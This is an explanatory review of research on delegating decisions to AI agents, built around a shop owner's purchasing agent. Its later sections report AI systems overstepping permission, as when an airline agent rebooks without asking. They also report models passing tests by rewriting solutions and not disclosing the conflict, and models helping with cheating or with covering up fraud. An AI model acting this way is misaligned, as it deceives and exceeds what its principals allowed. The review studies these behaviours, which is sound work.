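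In Liu and Liu's experiments, a short, structured restatement of the relevant facts just before the judgment raised the effect to 8.5 points in the longest filings. Neither extra reasoning nor repeating the passage word for word restored the lost influence. For the shop, this suggests having the agent fill in the price, length and renewal terms of each offer immediately before it chooses. The experiments concerned investment judgments, so it's a guess whether the remedy would work as well for purchasing, but it would be easy to try.

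The decision to delegate depends on more than appraisal. *To Delegate or Not to Delegate?* (Strunk, Banh and colleagues, 2024) reviews 26 articles and derives six factors that influence the decision. It relates these to attributes of the person, the system and the task, and to the level of delegation. It also analyses which factors occur together in the literature, though this probably reveals more about what researchers have studied than about what causes people to delegate. The paper calls for research on how the factors depend on one another. In the shop, for example, trust in the agent might matter much more for a contract than for a $20 order.

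### Distribution

*Distribution* is the step in which the principal transfers the rights and responsibilities to the delegate, either outright or through negotiation. The principal may also attach rules and limits, which Baird and Maruping call regulations.

The owner transferred the packaging task outright with one regulation, the $2,000 limit. In a negotiation, the agent might have said that the cheapest offers renew automatically and asked whether that was acceptable. The owner would then have added a second regulation before the agent answered any supplier. Svensson and Keller's students also mostly transferred tasks outright, though some negotiated matters such as which programming practices to follow.

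Delegation can be partial, although calling this step a transfer suggests that the owner either keeps the decision or gives it away. In *From Whether to How Much*, Mihale-Wilson (2025) objects to models that allow only these two options. She asked 272 participants about 23 everyday scenarios, and across them they chose partial delegation most often. She concludes that theories should treat delegation as a matter of degree.

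The study is exploratory, and people who answer questions about scenarios aren't handing over their own money or living with the result. Some may also pick a middle option because it feels safe. Even so, partial delegation was the most common choice in the data, and that would be hard to explain with a theory that left it out.

Baird and Maruping's framework allows for partial delegation, although the word "transfer" tends to obscure this. A principal can hand over parts of a task, or the whole task under strict rules. For example, a shop owner could personally choose a supplier from quotes the agent collects, or let the agent choose and sign by itself, but only for contracts under $500 that end within three months. These arrangements protect against different mistakes. In the first, the owner may still overlook a renewal clause. In the second, the agent can sign without review, but it can't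 commit the shop to very much. A scale from no delegation to full delegation could place both at the same point, so researchers also need to record which decisions the person kept.

### Coordination

*Coordination* covers what happens after the handover, mainly checking progress and changing the rules. It depends on accountability, predictability and common understanding. Predictability means that both parties understand the sequence of steps well enough to apply it to later tasks, and common understanding is the knowledge they share.

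The owner and the agent hardly coordinated. The owner checked nothing between the instruction and the final message, and the agent asked no questions. They also lacked common understanding on the one point that mattered, because they had never discussed the owner's dislike of automatic renewal.

Coordination takes time and attention. Svensson and Keller's students had more information about their own projects than the software did, while the software had more information about programming in general. The software could hold only a limited amount of text at once, so the students had to keep repeating what they had already entered. Some stopped delegating complicated tasks because this took too much effort. Current models can hold far more text, so users need to repeat themselves less.

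Coordination also brought benefits. Several students said the software kept offering the same failed fixes until they suggested a different cause for the error. Even a wrong suggestion could help by directing the search elsewhere. The students contributed a wider view of the problem and did not need to know the answer.

The outcome then feeds back into appraisal. When the agent reports that it has bought the packaging under budget, the owner thinks better of it and may hand over a larger purchase with fewer checks. The renewal charge arrives a year later, when the agent may already have signed several similar contracts. Feedback improves appraisal only if the principal finds out about failures, and some take a long time to appear.

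### When software delegates to people

Baird and Maruping allow software to be the principal, and Holldack, Banh and Strobel (2026), in *Agentic information systems*, also include systems that delegate tasks to people. Guggenberger, Lämmermann and colleagues (2023) studied delegation from AI to people in detail in *Task delegation from AI to humans*, reviewing 19 papers and interviewing 13 experts. They were motivated partly by experimental evidence that AI systems can be better than people at choosing which tasks to delegate.

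One of their examples is a breast cancer screening system from the company Vara. The software handles the mammograms it can classify with high confidence and refers the rest to a radiologist. This arrangement reduced the radiologist's workload and was more accurate than either the software or the radiologist alone, both at detecting cancer and at clearing healthy patients.

Guggenberger and colleagues apply *principal-agent theory*, the branch of economics that deals with delegates who know things their principals don't and may have different goals. The theory describes two problems. *Hidden information* arises before the principal delegates, when the principal can't tell how capable the delegate is. *Hidden action* arises afterward, when the delegate may act in its own interest without the principal noticing.

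Both problems change when software is the principal. To decide who should read a scan, the software needs to estimate the radiologist's accuracy on scans of that kind and, ideally, how busy the radiologist is. It also needs a good estimate of its own accuracy. Experts described people who fear that the software will replace them and who might feed it false data to make it perform worse. Guggenberger and colleagues add a cause missing from the standard theory, people's attitude toward taking instructions from software. Several experts thought that seeing the software perform well improved this attitude more than explanations of how it works did.

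All 13 experts wanted a person to be able to take back control. Several pointed out that people often can't tell when they should, because they can't see how the software reached its decision. A few of the experts' other suggestions are hard to reconcile with this goal. Three raised the possibility of not telling people that their instructions come from software. Someone who doesn't know that software assigned a task has no reason to look for the kinds of mistakes that software makes.

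It is debatable whether the software in such cases is really a principal. The clinic wants accurate screening, chose the software, and employs the radiologist, so one could equally say that the clinic delegated the sorting of scans to the software and that referring a scan is part of that task. Several of the experts said something close to this, since they thought a person still has to set the overall target. The information problems remain either way, because the software still has to judge whether it or the radiologist would read a scan better. But treating the clinic as the principal makes it easier to see that the clinic should answer for how the scans are sorted.

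Guggenberger and colleagues reach a similar position on responsibility by another route. They call the software accountable for the outcome but note that legal systems generally recognize only humans as responsible, so a person must bear legal responsibility. They add that the more human checks an organization adds for this purpose, the less efficiency it gains from letting the software delegate. Like Baird and Maruping, they consider only one person and one system at a time.

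### Delegation fidelity

A principal may be unhappy with a delegate that produced a good result if, for instance, it overspent or read private email along the way. *Reinterpreting agency theory in the era of artificial intelligence* (2026) builds Delegated Agency Theory around this kind of judgment. Its central concept is *delegation fidelity*, or how closely users perceive the behavior they experience to match the delegation contract they believe they set. This contract is the user's understanding of the goals, limits, permissions and remedies, and need not be a legal document.

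The theory holds that four features of a product's design raise fidelity:

- **Contract specification quality:** how well the product helps the user state the mandate.
- **Capability-context fit:** whether the agent suits this task in this setting.
- **Governance visibility:** whether the user can see what the agent is doing and under which rules.
- **Recovery capacity:** whether the user can put things right afterward, for example by canceling the contract within a few days.

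According to the theory, these features reduce hidden information before the handover and hidden action during the work. Higher fidelity then improves how users judge the service in practical, symbolic and ethical terms, which affects whether they keep relying on it, complain or switch to another service. The theory includes a proposed measure, the user Delegation Quality Index, and an outline for testing, but no results yet.

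Fidelity is a better target than user satisfaction, because an agent could please its user with a cheap contract while ignoring a limit the user had set. But it still measures the user's perception, which can be wrong about both the mandate and the agent's behavior. An owner who vaguely remembers ruling out renewals would report low fidelity even if the instruction never mentioned them. An agent that broke a spending limit and left this out of its report could score very well. A company could therefore raise its score by improving its agent's conduct or just by writing more reassuring reports. To tell these apart, researchers would have to compare users' answers with the written instructions and a log of what the agent did.

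## Choosing which decisions to hand over

Since delegation can be partial, a principal has to choose which decisions to hand over. The shop owner answers about a hundred customer emails a week and could let an agent answer some of them. The sensible rule is to give each email to whichever of them will probably handle it better, after allowing for the work of handing it over and checking the reply.

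Suppose that getting a case right rather than wrong is worth V to the owner. The owner would get it right with probability p, and the agent with probability q. The owner should hand the case over if

V(q − p) > k,

where k is the cost of handing over and checking, minus the cost of the time the owner would have spent on the case. When delegating saves time overall, k is negative, and it can make sense to hand over a case that the agent does slightly worse. When mistakes are expensive, V is large, and a small difference in accuracy can outweigh the time saved.

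The rule compares the owner and the agent on a single case, so their average records aren't enough to apply it. An agent that is better on average may still be the worse choice for handling a complaint from a customer the owner has known for years. The owner has to estimate p and q before seeing either answer. Appraising the agent helps the owner estimate q. To estimate p, the owner has to know where they tend to go wrong, which is hard because wrong answers often feel right to the person giving them.

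Fügener, Grahl and colleagues call this ability *metaknowledge* in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*. They suggest a simpler rule, which is to delegate a task unless you are certain of the answer. This requires no estimate of the AI's ability, because someone who would get a case wrong anyway loses no accuracy by handing it over.

### A worked example

Suppose 60 of the 100 emails are easy and 40 are hard. The owner answers 95% of the easy ones correctly but only 50% of the hard ones. The agent answers 85% of the easy ones correctly and 80% of the hard ones. For simplicity, the example ignores the time and effort of handing over emails and checking the agent's answers.

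| Who answers | Easy emails right (of 60) | Hard emails right (of 40) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The owner answers everything | 57 | 20 | 77 |
| The agent answers everything | 51 | 32 | 83 |
| Perfect sorting | 57 | 32 | 89 |
| The owner hands over half the hard emails and a fifth of the easy ones | 55.8 | 26 | 81.8 |

The owner in the last row is two and a half times as likely to hand over a hard email as an easy one, which shows some metaknowledge. Even so, this owner would do better to hand over every email.

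If the owner hands over a share h of the hard emails and a share e of the easy ones, the expected number of right answers is

77 + 12h − 6e,

because each hard email handed over adds 0.3 right answers on average and each easy one loses 0.1. To beat the agent's 83, h has to be greater than ½ + e/2. Even an owner who never hands over an easy email has to hand over more than half of the hard ones. An owner who hands over a fifth of the easy ones has to hand over more than 60% of the hard ones.

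### Who sorts better

Fügener and colleagues tested how well people choose which decisions to hand to an AI. They had workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, label 100 photographs, choosing from ten labels for each. The AI was an image-recognition network, much older and narrower than current language models.

People working alone labeled 71.7% of the images correctly, and the AI labeled 77.0% correctly. A group that could pass any image to the AI got 74.0%, which was not significantly better than working alone. As in the example, people who could choose what to delegate did worse than if they had delegated everything.

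The researchers then calculated what would have happened if the AI had done the delegating. It would pass an image to a person whenever its estimated chance of being right fell below average human accuracy. This rule gave 87.0% accuracy, close to the maximum of 89.9%, which counts an image as correct if either the person or the AI would label it correctly. Only three of the 146 pairings did worse than the AI alone.

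The AI could do this because its confidence was informative. On average, it estimated a 76.9% chance of being right, and it was right on 77 of the 100 images. Among the easier images, people sensibly delegated the harder ones more often. But among the 41 images that fewer than 70% of people could label, how often people delegated was unrelated to difficulty.

A second experiment with 453 participants tested whether some people simply dislike giving work to an AI. The researchers explained the rule to one group and enforced it for another by automatically giving the AI every image for which the participant reported less than full certainty. People were willing to delegate, but they still delegated the wrong images. Delegation rose from 13% of images to about a third, while accuracy rose only from 74.8% to 76.7% with the explanation and 77.5% with enforcement.

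The rule may have been partly to blame. When participants reported a certainty of 3 out of 4, they labeled 68% of the images correctly by themselves. Sending these images to the AI helps only if the AI does better than 68% on them, and it may not have. The published averages imply that the AI correctly labeled only about 64% of the images that people got wrong, well below its usual accuracy of 77%. People and AI often find the same cases hard, so the clean split in the worked example is optimistic.

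Feedback didn't help either. In a third experiment, Fügener and colleagues showed some participants the correct answer and the AI's answer after every image, but neither their accuracy nor their rate of delegation changed noticeably.

The AI in these experiments never actually handed work to people. The researchers constructed its delegation afterward from people's answers. Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, tested actual delegation with 196 participants. They trained one model to label distorted photographs and another to predict whether a person would label each one correctly. The system then applied the sorting rule without the costs, giving participants the images that it predicted they would label better than the first model.

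Participants correctly labeled 84.5% of the images the AI handed over to them, while the AI would have got only 60% right. A control group correctly labeled 67.1% of randomly chosen images. Together, the AI and its human partners reached 80.0% accuracy, compared with 75.8% for the AI alone. Participants did equally well, and were equally satisfied with the task, whether or not they knew that an AI had chosen their images.

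Hemmer and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to *self-efficacy*, a person's confidence in their ability to do the task. The evidence for this is weak because they measured confidence after the task. The AI had picked images that people tend to get right, and labeling a series of those is likely to make anyone feel confident. The team's accuracy still improved, whether or not self-efficacy contributed.

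Labeling photographs is an unusually good setting for an AI that delegates, because it can use many images with known answers to learn where it and people each make mistakes. An agent that buys packaging has much less to learn from, since nobody keeps a large collection of contracts marked right or wrong for this shop.

### Designing a delegate around what people can't see

Even a person with perfect self-knowledge may be unable to tell some cases apart. In *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025) examine what this means for the design of the delegate. In their model, the person and the machine observe different features of a case. When cases look the same to the person, they must either act on all of them or hand them all over, and they don't review what the machine does. The machine also can't tell some cases apart, though not the same ones as the person.

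Their smallest example has four equally likely cases. To put it in the shop, suppose the owner knows whether a busy season is coming, and the agent knows whether a supplier is having a sale. The right number of extra pallets of boxes to buy is:

| | No sale | Sale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quiet season | 0 | 1 |
| Busy season | 0 | 10 |

The loss from a decision is the square of the difference between the number of pallets bought and the right number. Because the owner can't see whether there is a sale, the best choice is to buy the average right number for the season. This is half a pallet in a quiet season, with an average loss of 0.25, and five pallets in a busy one, with an average loss of 25.

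An agent designed to be as accurate as possible by itself would buy 5.5 pallets in a sale, the average of 1 and 10, because it can't see the season. Its average loss would be about 10.1 in either season, so the owner would use it only in busy seasons. The average loss across all four cases would then be about 5.2.

But if the owner uses the agent only in busy seasons, the designer can make it buy ten pallets whenever there is a sale. The agent then makes no mistakes in those seasons, and the average loss falls to 1/8, all of it from the owner's own decisions in quiet seasons. The redesigned agent would have twice the loss of the original if it acted alone all year.

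If the right number in the bottom corner is N instead of 10, the loss with the original agent grows roughly with N², while the loss with the redesigned agent stays at 1/8. So the loss with the most accurate agent can be arbitrarily larger than the loss with an agent designed for the cases people will give it.

The redesigned agent works because being asked to act reveals the season. If the owner simply mentioned the season, an agent could get all four cases right. So the result matters most for knowledge that people can't fully put into words, and Greenwood and colleagues think this includes many of a shopper's preferences. Their model also assumes that people know whether they or the machine do better on average in each group of similar-looking cases. Fügener and colleagues' participants often didn't know this about difficult images.

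Finding the best delegate is computationally hard in general, although efficient methods exist for some kinds of task. A designer could instead keep retraining the agent on the cases users give it. This never makes the team worse in the researchers' model, but it can settle on a design far from the best one.

A company that wants people to use its agent as much as possible may deliberately choose a worse design. Suppose a sale in the busy season calls for five pallets instead of ten. An agent that buys 1.6 pallets in every sale would do slightly better than the owner in both seasons, so the owner would always use it. The average loss would be about 3, compared with 1/8 for an agent that the owner used only in busy seasons. High usage is therefore poor evidence that an agent divides the work well.

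### Advisor, Coach or Delegate

Many products let people get help from an AI without handing over the decision. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of help with full delegation in an experiment where 243 participants played a trading game in groups of three. Each player had colored chips that were worth different amounts to different players, so a swap could benefit both sides. Players took turns proposing swaps, and the other two accepted or declined.

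Every group played three games in random order, with a different kind of AI help in each. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash powered all three kinds. On every turn, players could use the AI or ignore it. The researchers measured each group's gains from trading as a share of the most it could have gained, and compared this with a share of 0.537 for groups without AI in an earlier study.

| Mode | What the AI does | Participants who preferred it | Change in group gain |
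| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advisor | Recommends a move that the player can accept or change | 44% | +0.006 |
| Coach | Comments on a move that the player has drafted | 15% | +0.026 |
| Delegate | Makes the move, with no chance for the player to change it | 19% | +0.084 |

The remaining 21% preferred no AI. Participants who liked the Advisor often mentioned its good advice, and many also valued staying in control. The instructions didn't state that the AI was better at the game than most people, so some caution was reasonable.

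Only access to the Delegate produced a clear gain for groups, and even that gain is uncertain. It was statistically significant by itself (p = 0.033) but not after correcting for three comparisons (p = 0.10). The estimate also implies that groups with the Delegate reached about 0.62, whereas simulated groups in which the AI made every move reached only 0.595, even though players used the Delegate for slightly less than half of their offers. People and AI may have complemented each other, but it's at least as likely that the estimate is too high.

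Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference between the modes to a "human filter". The AI tended to propose larger trades, and players made them more cautious or ignored them. Players who asked the Advisor for an offer changed it 29% of the time, more often shrinking the trade than enlarging it. After hearing from the Coach, only 30.5% changed their offer, and players kept their original decision to accept or decline 96% of the time. The Delegate's offers went straight to the other players.

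Their figures only partly support this explanation. Accepted trades that began with an AI-assisted offer were about as common with the Advisor as with the Delegate, and worth about as much (3.20 and 3.29 units for the two traders combined). Most of the difference came from trades that players proposed without help, which were worth 2.68 in Advisor games and 3.11 in Delegate games. Players ignored the Advisor no more often than they ignored the Delegate. The researchers suggest that the Delegate's good offers improved the offers around them, but it's unclear why the Advisor's equally good offers didn't do the same.

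Unassisted players in Delegate games gained 21.6% more than players in the earlier games without AI. This is some evidence that the Delegate wasn't exploiting them. But the result fell just short of significance even before correction (p = 0.054), and these players had chosen not to use the Delegate, so they may have been better at bargaining.

The comparison between modes was also slightly unfair to the Advisor and the Coach. Players had 60 seconds for each proposal, and the AI took more than ten seconds to respond. This left less time to read the Advisor's recommendation or the Coach's comments, while players using the Delegate had nothing left to do.

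### From chips to contracts

In the trading game, the experimenters decided what each chip was worth to each player, so they could say when a player was wrong to change an offer. Nobody has such a list of values for the shop owner. The owner might change an agent's draft from a one-year contract to a three-month one because the lease ends in the spring, but someone who scores only the price would see a person spoiling a good deal.

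Zhu and colleagues make a similar point about fairness. Players liked even swaps, such as one chip for one chip, which reduced the total gain in the nine-turn game but might build trust between people who expect to deal with each other again. The players also didn't know that others were using AI, and might have been more suspicious of the Delegate's offers if they had. So there is little reason to expect the three modes to rank the same way in an ordinary business.

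People's difficulty in judging their own ability probably carries over better, because it doesn't depend on the rules of a game. Fügener and colleagues cite earlier research in which training barely improved metaknowledge. Outside the laboratory, late or missing feedback gives people even less chance to learn which cases to hand over.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) tested more realistic work. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks, such as evaluating vendor contracts, either without AI or with one of 13 language models. Experienced professionals graded the results. Access to a model raised the average grade from 3.3 to 3.9 out of 7, and each year of progress in the models reduced the time people took by about 8%. But the quality of people's work with AI stayed about the same across model generations, while the quality of the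 models' output alone kept improving.

Merali concludes that users limit what they get out of stronger models. This fits the idea of a human filter, and the tasks studied resembled real jobs. The graders, though, were outsiders who judged the work against a professional standard, so they could recognize a badly argued contract review but not one that overlooked something a particular owner would refuse.

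### Are people and AI better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known attempt to combine the experimental evidence. It covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with AI systems older than today's language models. It measures effects with *Hedges' g*, the difference between two average scores divided by how much scores typically vary.

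On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but adding a person made the result worse when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

One set of experiments in the analysis used the same design for different tasks. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people got 55% right, the AI 73%, and people with AI advice 69%. When identifying birds, people got 81% right, the AI 73%, and people with AI advice 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI, which would mean that people have the most metaknowledge on the tasks they least need to delegate.

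This problem persists with generative AI, though earlier evidence suggested it might be disappearing. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall loss or gain in the studies from 2022 and 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) has since repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find and analyze the studies. Across 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but in the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two (g = −0.35).

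Results varied widely between the experiments behind these averages. The analysis also covers only peer-reviewed work, so many of the models in it are probably well behind those of late 2026. On tasks with a clear right answer, people should find it harder to improve on a stronger AI's answers unless they are good at spotting its remaining mistakes.

Some recent experiments have still found gains from combining people and AI. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people answered 55.5% of questions correctly by themselves. With GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, they did better than either they or the model did alone. They improved even on questions the AI couldn't solve alone, so they weren't just copying its answers. *Measuring Human-AI and AI-AI Teams in Multi-turn Layout Creation* (2026) found the opposite when people instructed an AI to reproduce a layout. Human-AI teams ended up further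 from the target than AI-only teams, mainly because they got the proportions of individual elements wrong. The paper suggests that ordinary language conveys a layout's overall structure better than its exact proportions.

People may also need more practice than most experiments give them. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reexamined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that most studies left out features that help people learn. Combining humans and AI produced somewhat better results in studies that told participants how they had done, though the evidence is tentative. Fügener and colleagues found no such benefit, but their participants had only about an hour to learn.

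Most of this research doesn't test the sorting rule directly. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance, and their average gain over the better of the two working alone was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when people and AI divided the work. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that those experiments may have differed in other ways, and they call for controlled experiments on how to assign the parts.

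## What the user supplies: instructions, data and goals

A delegate has to work from what the principal gives it. The shop owner gave the packaging agent one sentence of instructions and access to two accounts. A more careful sentence might have produced a better contract, but it isn't clear how much better, or whether the choice of agent would have mattered more.

People give software four kinds of input. An *explicit rule* specifies what the software should do in a given case, such as reject any contract that renews automatically. The software has to find the pattern itself when people give it *examples*, as when the owner uploads five old contracts and marks the good ones. A *stated goal* specifies a result, such as a year's packaging for under $2,000. People also produce *data* by using a system. The owner's mailbox, for example, holds years of orders, complaints and cancellations that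 nobody wrote to instruct an agent.

A rule helps only in the cases it covers, whereas a goal applies to every case but leaves the agent to work out how to achieve it. Data can reveal preferences the owner never thought to state, but it records only what the owner did, which may not be what they wanted. For example, someone who kept three renewing contracts may have hated all of them.

### Why every mandate is incomplete

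To leave nothing to the agent, the owner would have to foresee every term a supplier might offer and decide how much each is worth. Even ten optional terms allow 1,024 different contracts. The owner has no opinion about most of these and would form one only on seeing the offer.

Agents are useful largely because they spare people the work of specifying each step, as *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) argues with the example of driverless taxis. A driverless taxi would save passengers little effort if they had to specify every lane change.

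Economists call a contract *incomplete* when it doesn't provide for everything that could happen. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra treat the text a person writes for an AI agent as an incomplete contract. Nobody can write instructions for every contingency, and what people do write reflects their own view of the task.

Most gaps in a mandate are harmless. An omission does damage when what was left out conflicts with what was asked for. Suppose one supplier offers a year's boxes for $1,850 with no renewal, another offers them for $1,400 with automatic renewal, and avoiding renewal is worth $600 to the owner. An agent that looks only at price picks the second offer, which leaves the owner $150 worse off. If the offer without renewal had also been cheaper, the omission would have done no harm. The conflict arises here because suppliers can afford a low first-year price if they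 expect the customer to stay.

An agent can also ask the user for missing information. *HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on the same tasks with different amounts of human involvement. In one task, a user asks an airline's agent for the cheapest flight on the following day and doesn't mention wanting to move from business class to economy. Working alone, the agent kept the business cabin and changed the booking without permission. When it worked with the user as an equal partner, it asked about the cabin and got the booking right. When the user led and the agent assisted, the booking was also correct but took 50% more turns.

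Across six domains, equal partnership recovered, at best, 65.4% of the tasks that agents had failed on their own. Wu and colleagues found that giving humans even more authority sometimes made results worse. The benchmark also works best for gaps that an agent can recognize. An airline booking always has a cabin class, so an agent can tell when that detail is missing. The packaging agent had less reason to suspect that its owner cared about renewal.

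### Cheating by rule, by example and by goal

The kind of input can also change what people are willing to ask for. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this with a task that psychologists and economists have used in hundreds of studies. Participants watch a die roll in private, report the result, and earn one cent for each point they report. Over ten rolls, honest reporting earns 35 cents on average, while always reporting a six earns 60.

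The first study randomly assigned 597 people to four conditions. One group reported the rolls themselves, and the other three had a machine report for them:

- **Rules:** participants told the machine which number to report for each of the six possible rolls.
- **Examples:** they chose one of three datasets to train it on. The reports in these datasets were always accurate, sometimes too high, or always six.
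- **Goals:** they set a dial with seven positions, running from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

A second study, with 801 participants, let people in the three machine conditions choose whether to delegate. About half did, regardless of the kind of input the machine took. The results were almost the same as in the first study, although the second study's figures for delegation cover only the people who chose it.

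| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
| --- | --- |
| In person | about 95% |
| By writing rules | about 75% |
| By choosing training data | about 50% |
| By setting a goal | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues had predicted that people would be less honest with examples and goals, because these offer *plausible deniability*. People avoid cheating partly because they don't want to seem dishonest to themselves or others. A participant who cheats by writing rules has to state that a 1 should become a 6, while one who sets a goal with a dial can ask for profit and let the machine find the method. Even if this vagueness makes cheating more comfortable, it may not make the participant less blameworthy.

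Participants probably understood what would happen. A separate group shown the three datasets mostly predicted correctly how a machine trained on each would behave. So the deniability seems to come from not having to state the lie explicitly, even when participants could guess the outcome.

The 15% figure may exaggerate the effect of goals, though. If only the "maximize accuracy" end of the dial counts as honest, someone who set the dial at random would look honest one time in seven, or 14%. People didn't choose at random, since far more than a seventh of them cheated as much as possible. But the dial has five positions between honesty and full cheating, which makes it easier to settle somewhere in the middle than with three datasets, only one of which is a compromise. Changing the labels on the dial didn't alter the result, but changing the number of positions would be a more useful check.

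Nobody had predicted the fall in honesty from 95% to 75% among people who wrote rules. People may feel more distant from a lie when a machine reports it. Or lying may be easier with a rule because they decide once for all ten rolls, whereas someone who reports in person has to lie again each time. The experiments don't separate these explanations. If the second is right, giving a written rule to a human assistant who applies it to every roll should have much the same effect. Plausible deniability explains the fall poorly, because a rule leaves nothing vague. The cause also can't simply be that dishonest people prefer to delegate, since the first study assigned people to conditions at random.

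The stakes in these studies were a few cents, and nobody in particular lost money when a participant cheated. But the studies show that how a product collects instructions can affect what its users ask for. Many business tools have a control like the dial, such as a slider between "protect margins" and "maximize sales".

### Asking for it in writing

Most people now instruct agents in ordinary language. Köbis and colleagues examined this in a third study, in which 390 people wrote instructions for a human agent and for a machine agent, and also reported die rolls themselves. Another 975 people acted as the human agents and earned more if they followed the instructions they received.

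The writers said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as among people who wrote rules. This doesn't fit well with a simple version of the deniability explanation, because a sentence can be as vague as a dial. Perhaps it takes more nerve to write a hint than to pick a vague option that someone else has labeled. Outside raters judged 40% of the instructions dishonest, mainly because they saw many more requests for partial cheating than the writers did. Some writers may have been hinting, though raters can also read a hint into a clumsy sentence.

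People didn't ask machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. In a fourth study, a tax game, participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers and then declared their income, with a 35% tax going to the Red Cross. On average, they intended machine agents to declare 82.9% of their income and human agents to declare 85.0%, a small difference.

The human and machine agents differed much more in how often they complied with dishonest requests. In the die-roll task, GPT-4 carried out 93% of the requests for full cheating and people carried out 42%, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research. In the tax game, the figures were 61% and 26%. The difference persisted when the researchers gave each kind of agent the instructions meant for the other.

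Those figures are now mostly of historical interest because the models tested, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are several generations old. Newer tests show large differences between models, but they use other tasks, so they can't show whether compliance with this kind of request has risen or fallen overall. In one such test, *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a company's chief executive tells an AI agent to help cover up fraud and violent crime. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2 refused in all ten runs. Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused once, and GLM 4.7, from the Chinese company Z.ai, never refused.

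Such differences seem to arise even when models recognize that a request is improper. *TenetBench* (2026) tested models, mainly in Russian, against professional codes of ethics and found that they largely agreed about which requests were improper but differed in how many they declined. The models that declined more still helped with a legitimate version of the same request. Two models did more improper work, often with a warning attached, when they reasoned before answering.

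A model can also cheat when nobody asks it to. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave models programming tasks that they couldn't complete honestly, because one of the tests contradicted the task. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts and nearly always reported the contradiction. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its attempts, for example by rewriting its solution to pass the bad test. Together, the three models that cheated clearly explained the conflict in only 27% of their cheating attempts.

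In the older experiments, Köbis and colleagues added three kinds of warning to the instructions, ranging from a general reminder about fairness and integrity to an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls. The ban worked best, especially at the end of the user's own message, so users who want honest work may benefit from adding one. The researchers found this result discouraging because somebody has to write a new ban for every task.

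### Who wrote the instructions

Imas and colleagues tested whether people using the same AI model get similar results when their agents negotiate over a used car, a 2020 Toyota Camry. Each participant wrote one "strategic playbook" for an AI agent buying the car and another for an agent selling it, and the agents then negotiated with those of other participants. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000. A deal therefore created $4,000 for the two sides to divide, and neither side gained anything if they failed to agree.

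Everyone had the same information and the same goal of getting as much of the $4,000 as possible. Participants saw examples of good and bad instructions and could run as many practice negotiations as they liked before submitting their own. Other people negotiated over the same car without AI.

The abstract of *Agentic Interactions* (2026) reports that results varied at least as much between AI agents as between human negotiators, and probably more. Much of the variation depended on who wrote the agent's instructions, and this effect persisted across opponents. Bronevetsky (2026), in notes on a talk by Imas that are also titled *Agentic Interactions*, puts the share of variation that depended on the individual people at 73%. According to Imas's slides, the participants' measured characteristics explained about 16.9% of the variation, and the content of their instructions, which the researchers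 converted into lists of numbers called *embeddings*, explained 63%.

These figures overlap because a person's characteristics affect what they write, so adding the figures up would be misleading. An embedding also captures what a text is about but doesn't show which sentence earned the extra money. The 63% shows that instructions mattered a great deal in this game, but users can't learn from it how to write better ones.

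The agents had no information about who their principals were. Even so, the principals' gender and personality helped to predict the results, sometimes in the opposite direction from negotiations between people. Bronevetsky notes that the gender gap was one of the effects that reversed. A participant's gender could affect the price only through the text they wrote, which suggests that men and women wrote systematically different playbooks.

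Imas and colleagues use the term *machine fluency* for the ability to get an agent to pursue one's own objective, and warn that it could become a new source of inequality. Some of what they measured may just be effort. The negotiations paid a bonus of at most $4, and people who ran twenty practice rounds for it probably ended up with better playbooks than people who ran none. The game also rewards negotiating better than the other side. If every participant became more fluent, fewer negotiations might fail, but otherwise one side's gain would still be the other's loss.

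Imas and colleagues also propose the term *specification hazard* for the risk that an agent pursues something its principal didn't intend, because the instructions are incomplete and the principal can't see what the agent aims for in cases they don't cover. This differs from the hidden action of principal-agent theory. The packaging agent worked hard to get a low price, and paying it a bonus for doing so would have made things worse. They conclude that with AI agents, incentives will matter less and getting the agent to share the principal's objective will matter more.

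Changing the model made little difference in the car negotiations, though those models were from 2025 and better ones might solve the problem by guessing what people mean. Bronevetsky expects differences between people to shrink as developers train agents specifically to negotiate, because such agents would depend less on how a principal phrases instructions. The differences could also grow, since real principals want different things, while participants in the experiment all wanted the same thing.

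Results also depend on who the user is, apart from the text they supply. MIT Sloan describes research by Aral and Ju in which giving an AI an extroverted personality improved the work of Latin American participants but worsened that of East Asian ones. A neurotic AI helped participants in Asia and hurt those in Latin America and the Middle East. Aral and Ju have founded a company that matches people with AI personalities, so they have a commercial interest in such effects being large. The results are also regional averages, so they shouldn't be read as advice for a particular person.

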